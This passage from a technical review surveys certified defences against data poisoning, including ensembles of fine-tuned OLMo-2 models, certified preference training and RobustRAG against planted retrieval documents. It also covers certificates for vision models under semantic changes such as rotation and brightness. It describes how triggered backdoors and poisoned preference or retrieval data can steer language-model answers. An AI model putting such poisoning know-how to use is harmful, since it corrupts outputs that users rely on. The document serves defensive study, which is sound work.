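Their largest experiment tested a model that chooses which external software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2, an open one-billion-parameter model, on each shard. They defined as harmful every valid call other than the one the ensemble chose. For the median test case, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training set, to cause such a call. The highest bound possible with 500 models is 250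 examples. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for OLMo-2 without fine-tuning.

This certificate covers about as many poisoned examples as Souly and colleagues needed for their attack, but only in the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained OLMo-2, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be present in every copy and could change all 500 votes. The certificate is useful to a company that trusts its base model but not the examples it collects for fine-tuning. It gives no protection against poisoned web pages in the pretraining data, which Souly and colleagues studied in their main experiment.

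Response time is the other obstacle. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models share the earlier ones, made responses about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

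Ghitu and Wicker also certified preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They used 20 shards and three models of one to four billion parameters. Against five changes to the data, DPA certified that the first token would stay the same for 45% to 70% of prompts, depending on the model. Targeted Partition Aggregation certified that the first token of a known unsafe answer could not appear for 96% to 99% of prompts. Against nine changes, close to the limit for 20 models, the ranges fell to 10–46% for DPA and 26–55% for Targeted Partition Aggregation.

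A collective version of the certificate raised the validity figure at nine changes to between 93% and 99%. It calculates how many prompts in a group of 100 the same poisoned examples could affect. That is appropriate if the attacker wants to corrupt many answers, but an attacker who targets a single prompt can use every change against it, and the lower figures then apply.

Practical attacks did less damage than the worst case. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with a trigger phrase. In the most successful case, the attack raised the share of answers mentioning the subject by 49 percentage points in a single model and by 6 points in the ensemble of 20. The attack poisoned far more data than any certificate from 20 models can cover, so the result is evidence about one attack, not a guarantee.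 Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems their certificates leave unsolved.

### Certifying the training of a single model

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) needs only one model rather than an ensemble. Starting from the model's initial parameters, it calculates at each training step the range of values each parameter could take under any permitted poisoning. If every model within the final ranges gives the same answer to an input, that answer is certified. The method applies to ordinary training, and Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining it with voting. However, the calculation overestimates each range and carries the excess into later steps, so the final ranges can become too wide to certify anything, even for a robust model.

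An exact calculation removes the overestimate. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) formulates the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack, so the result is either a proof of robustness or a working example of poisoning. The computation required limits the method to small, linear models for now. The guarantee applies only to one random seed and one fixed order of the training data.

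Voting certificates treat a backdoor's trigger as part of the input and set no limit on it. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) includes the trigger in its threat model, with separate limits on the number of altered training examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label and the change to the test input. Its defence, a form of randomized smoothing, trains models on random samples of the data, adds noise to the examples and to the test input, and averages the predictions. Rose and Oprea use an f-divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to bound how far the permitted changes can shift the distribution of noisy training sets and inputs, and hence the average prediction.

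This allows certificates for combinations of attacks that earlier proofs had to treat separately. However, the certificates assume that the attacker alters existing examples without adding or removing any, which excludes someone who publishes new web pages. The limits on features and triggers are usually Lp norms, and a small L2 limit again excludes a trigger the size of a visible sticker.

### Corrupted documents at the time of the answer

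An attacker can also influence a language model without changing its training data. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents for each question and gives the model the passages it finds. Anyone who can plant a document in the collection may be able to change the answer. RobustRAG (Chong Xiang and colleagues, 2024) and PRA-RAG protect answers against such corrupted documents.

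RobustRAG takes a separate vote from each passage instead of each shard. As Ghitu and Wicker describe it, the model first answers the question from each passage alone, so a bad passage can corrupt only one answer. One version then collects the keywords that appear in many answers and asks the model to write a final answer from them. The other combines the model's next-token probabilities across passages and relies on the result only when the leading token is far enough ahead.

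This defence requires no retraining, so it avoids the computation needed to train hundreds of base models. The number of poisoned passages it must cover is also much smaller than 250, because only the passages retrieved for a question can affect its answer. But the attacker can choose the question in advance and write documents that the search will rank highly. If ten passages reach the model and the attacker wrote six of them, the corrupted answers are in the majority, however many clean documents the collection contains.

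## Whether semantic changes can be specified well enough to certify

A patch certificate covers patches up to a stated area, and a poisoning certificate covers up to a stated number of poisoned training examples. A certificate for a semantic transformation covers a stated range of settings, such as the angle of a rotation or the size of a brightness shift. The proof has to hold for every setting in that range because the attacker may choose any of them.

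Some semantic changes move an image far in L2 distance but can be described by very few parameters. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses this to certify robustness by randomizing those parameters instead of every pixel.

### Smoothing over a single number

For brightness, TSS draws one random number for each copy of the image and adds it to every pixel value in that copy, making some copies darker than the original and others lighter. The base model classifies the copies, and TSS returns the most common answer.

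The proof relies on brightness shifts adding up. If an attacker brightens an image by 0.3 and the defence then darkens it by 0.1, the result is the same as brightening it once by 0.2. The attacker's shift therefore only moves the centre of the range of brightness levels that the defence samples, and the argument from overlapping distributions works as it does for pixel noise. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other setting.

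The certified shift is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). This is the same formula as for pixel noise, except that σ is now the standard deviation of the brightness shift. With σ = 0.2, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified shift is 0.1 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. An L2 radius of 2.5 on an ImageNet picture certifies a brightness shift of 0.006. The new certificate does not depend on the number of pixels, because the noise has only one dimension.

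Gaussian blur is also resolvable, because two blurs combine into one whose squared radius is the sum of their squared radii. An attacker can only add blur, so TSS draws its random amounts of blur from an exponential distribution, which has no negative values. With this distribution, TSS certified more blur on average than with the two others that Li and colleagues tried.

### Why rotation needs a different proof

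Rotating a picture twice by 15° gives a slightly different picture from rotating it once by 30°. The pixels of a rotated image rarely line up with the original grid, so software computes each new pixel by blending nearby original ones, and a second rotation blends the results again. Scaling has the same problem. The argument used for brightness fails here because further rotations of the attacker's image do not match any rotation of the original.

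TSS instead returns to ordinary pixel noise and uses its L2 certificates to fill the gaps between angles:

1. It rotates the image to a series of closely spaced angles across the range.
2. At each of these angles, it finds the L2 radius within which the smoothed prediction cannot change.
3. It calculates an upper bound on the L2 distance from the image at any angle in the range to the nearest image in the series.
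4. If every image in the series gets the same label and the bound is less than the smallest radius, that label holds for the whole range.

The third step uses a second, finer series of angles. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 main angles with 200 finer ones in each gap. They measured the distance at each finer angle and added a margin based on the fastest rate it could change between those angles. This takes much less computation than running the smoothed model at every finer angle. Even so, certification on ImageNet took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per image.

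Pixel noise also lowers accuracy on clean images. The undefended ImageNet model classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 72.2% for the brightness defence and only 46.2% for the rotation defence. Halving the noise raised the rotation defence's clean accuracy to 55.6% but cut its certified accuracy from 30.4% to 9.8%.

### What the proof adds to measured robustness

Li and colleagues compared certified accuracy with accuracy under attack on 500 ImageNet pictures:

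| Change | Limit | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation and brightness | ±30° and ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |

For brightness and blur, the defence helps greatly, and the proof covers nearly all of the measured robustness. For rotation, TSS and the undefended model differ under attack by only 0.8 percentage points, or four pictures. For scaling, the undefended model does better by 13 points. The proof gives certainty for rotation and scaling, but the defended model is no more robust in practice than the undefended one.

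That certainty is also less useful when the attacker controls a single number. A tester can try thousands of angles on each picture, so the undefended model's 37.0% is probably close to its true worst case. Combined changes are harder to search and do more damage. When the attacker could both rotate the picture and change its brightness, the undefended model's accuracy fell to 21.2%, below what TSS could prove. Li and colleagues also allowed for imprecise transformations by adding an arbitrary pixel change with an L2 size of up to 0.05. Certified accuracy barely changed, at 26.6%, while the undefended model's accuracy fell to 14.0%.

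### Proofs without random noise

Another family of methods calculates the values each pixel can take under a transformation and tracks them through the network. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) introduced Semantify-NN, which performs the transformation in extra layers placed before the network, so existing verifiers can analyse both together. Semantify-NN bounds each operation in the transformation separately, such as the sine and cosine in a rotation, so the errors accumulate.

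DeepG, introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019), treats the whole transformation as one function. As the rotation angle changes, each pixel's value traces a curve. DeepG samples points on the curve, draws one straight line below them and one above, and then moves the lines apart until they provably enclose the whole curve. A verifier passes these bounds through the network and checks that the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest. Splitting the range of angles into small intervals, such as 1° each, keeps the lines close to the curve.

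Unlike TSS certificates, which have a small chance of being wrong, these proofs are certain, but they have worked only on smaller images. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, reformulated DeepG to run on graphics processors. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, their version certified 65% of 100 test images, the same as DeepG, in 7.6 seconds per image instead of about 2,390. The reported figure for TSS over the same range is 70.6%, though with a different network and test images. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64×64 images, the new version certified 18% for rotations of up to 5°. The researchers want to verify networks that find the runway as an aircraft lands, and they rejected randomized smoothing because they need deterministic guarantees.

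### Where the formula and the camera differ

Even simple transformations must be defined differently from what a camera does. TSS allows brightened pixel values to exceed the maximum of 1, whereas an ordinary image file cuts them off there. Cutting them off breaks the rule the proof depends on, because darkening the picture does not restore detail that has already turned white. A certificate for a brightness shift of 0.4 therefore does not strictly cover a photograph in which that shift has turned the sky white.

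Each TSS certificate covers a transformation as the programmer defined it, which may differ from what a camera does. When TSS shifts a picture sideways, it fills the empty strip with a mirror image of what is already there, whereas a camera that turns sideways brings new scenery into view. When it rotates a picture, it blacks out everything beyond the largest circle that fits inside the frame. Neither choice is unreasonable. Li and colleagues note that for sideways shifts with a black border, one can test every possible position because there are finitely many.

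Changes in viewpoint are even harder to specify. When a camera tilts, a formula can compute the rotated picture from the original, but walking around a parked car reveals a side that the original photograph did not contain. Rain, fog and artistic style also have no short formula, so researchers have turned to models that learned such changes from data.

### Changes described by a learned model

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, used generative models, which turn a point in a "latent" space into a picture. Moving the point in a suitable direction can add rain or close a person's eyes. Their method, GCERT, requires that each direction change only one thing, and do so gradually. All versions of the picture then lie along a line segment in the latent space, which a verifier can follow exactly. If the verifier is exact too, a failed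 certificate means that some picture on the segment changes the prediction, whereas with looser methods the failure may come from the approximation. However, the certificate covers only changes that the generator can draw, and the generator needs enough training pictures of each kind of change.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for those extra pictures by describing the change in words. Cullen and Montague, who both worked on the paper, had argued that certification does not yet amount to security. The paper certifies CLIP, a model that converts pictures and phrases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that act as directions in a shared space. CLIP gives a picture the label whose direction is closest to the picture's own.

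To certify a change of shape in a photograph of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, the method takes two phrases, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The directions of their embeddings define a plane, and the method splits the photograph's embedding into a part in this plane and a remainder. It then rotates the first part towards the second phrase and keeps the remainder fixed. The difference between the scores of any two labels is A cos φ + B sin φ + C, where φ is the angle of rotation and A, B and C are constants calculated from the embeddings. The label can change only where such a difference is zero, so solving these equations finds every point where the label changes. In one example, on a scale where 1 is the full change, the label stayed "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then changed to "samosa".

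The calculation is exact for embeddings, but nothing guarantees that a real photograph of triangular gyoza has an embedding on the calculated path. Yang and colleagues tested this with sequences of pictures showing a gradual change. They fitted a path through the pictures' embeddings, then compared the fitted and calculated paths by the share of each over which the label stayed the same. On eight collections of real photographs, the average difference between the two shares ranged from zero to 26.8 percentage points when words defined the change. The largest difference was for aircraft seen from different viewpoints, while the difference for cars was 8.2 points. Some of the zeros are uninformative because the label never changed on either path. CLIP also helped to put the real photographs in order, so the comparison is not fully independent of the model under test.

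Yang and colleagues allow for the mismatch by letting a user set a distance δ. The certificate then covers every embedding within δ of the path, but less of the path can be certified. They did not measure how large δ must be for real pictures, which they say would need further annotation and calibration. They tested the wider certificate on embeddings sampled within the chosen distance, which supports the mathematics but cannot show whether photographs stay that close to the path. They warn against treating the results as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or safety-critical use.

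### When the geometry of the scene is known

Viewpoint can be specified without a learned model if the object is simple enough. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, consider a camera pointed at a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or runway markings. Standard camera geometry determines the ideal black-and-white image from any position and orientation. They trained a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation from the image, and sought a limit on its error.

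Their proof resembles the one for rotation in TSS. They tested the network on a grid of 1.58 million camera positions and orientations for a slow-vehicle sign, at steps of 50 mm and 5°. The worst position error on the grid was 375 mm, and adding 58 mm to cover the gaps between grid points gave a limit of about 434 mm. The limit on orientation error was 21.8°. Both limits are loose for a camera 0.35 to 1.5 metres from the sign, and the network's median position error on test images was only 57 mm. Classical geometric methods were usually more accurate when they found an answer, but the network returned an estimate for every test image and avoided the largest orientation errors those methods made.

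The theorem behind the margin also requires the ideal image to change at a limited rate as the camera moves, and the calculation sets that rate to 1. But an image made only of black and white pixels changes in jumps, however small the movement, so no finite rate holds exactly. The published limits are therefore less secure than "certified" suggests, although every error in the tests on synthetic images fell within them.

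Even when the geometry is known, certification requires assumptions about the rest of the scene. Santa Cruz and colleagues allow for a limited number of wrong pixels anywhere in the image, but state that a large object in front of the sign or a lighting change across the whole image can exceed that limit. Background objects require a separate filtering step, with its own assumption about how far they intrude on the target.

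### Whether robustness carries over to unlisted changes

An incomplete list of certified changes would matter less if robustness to those changes also protected against others, but results for Lp defences are discouraging. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Logan Engstrom and colleagues in which rotations and sideways shifts greatly reduced accuracy, even in models trained to resist Lp attacks. The same year, Daniel Kang and colleagues assembled a set of unfamiliar attacks on ImageNet models and found that existing defences gave little protection against them.

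TSS did somewhat better on a milder test. Li and colleagues took models trained for a combination of blur, brightness, contrast and sideways shifts, and ran them on standard collections of corrupted images at the highest severity. The collections contain about 20 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and frost. On CIFAR-10, TSS classified 67.4% of images correctly, compared with 53.9% for an undefended model and 65.6% for AugMix, a training method designed for such corruptions. On ImageNet, TSS reached 21.9%, better than the undefended model's 18.3% but worse than AugMix's 25.7%.

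Some of this benefit may come from overlap, since the corruptions also include blur and changes in brightness and contrast. None of these accuracies is certified. Nobody chose the corruptions to fool these models, so a deliberate attacker could probably do more damage.
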